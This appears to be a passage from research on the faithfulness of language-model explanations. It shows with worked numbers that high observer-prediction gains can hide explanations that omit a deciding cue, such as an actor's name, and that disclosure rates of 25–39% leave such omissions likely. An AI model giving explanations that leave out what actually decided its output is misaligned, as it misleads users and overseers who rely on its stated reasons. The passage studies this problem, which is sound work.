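Suppose a classifier labels 97 out of 100 edited reviews by the reviewer's opinion of the film and the other three by an actor's name. Its explanations cite only the reviewer's opinion. An observer predicts 72 of the labels correctly without the explanations and 97 with them. The gain is 25 out of a possible 28, or 89%, which is far higher than for any of the 18 real models, even though the explanations omit the name in all three cases where it determined the label.

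Real averages can hide the same pattern, and they varied widely by subject. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made the observers' predictions worse. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, the gains for the two models were 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations were least informative on the kinds of question where relying on an unmentioned cue would often be most objectionable.

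If explanations often omit a cue that decided the label, a user can take little reassurance from an explanation that doesn't mention it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an actor's name decided a label, and that explanations mention the name 25% of the time when it did and never when it didn't. After reading an explanation without the name, the user should still put the chance at about 16%. With a disclosure rate of 39%, it would be 13%. Chen, Benton and colleagues found these two disclosure rates for hints in older models, so they may not apply to a current classifier. The rate would have to reach about 80% before an explanation without the name lowered the chance to 5%.
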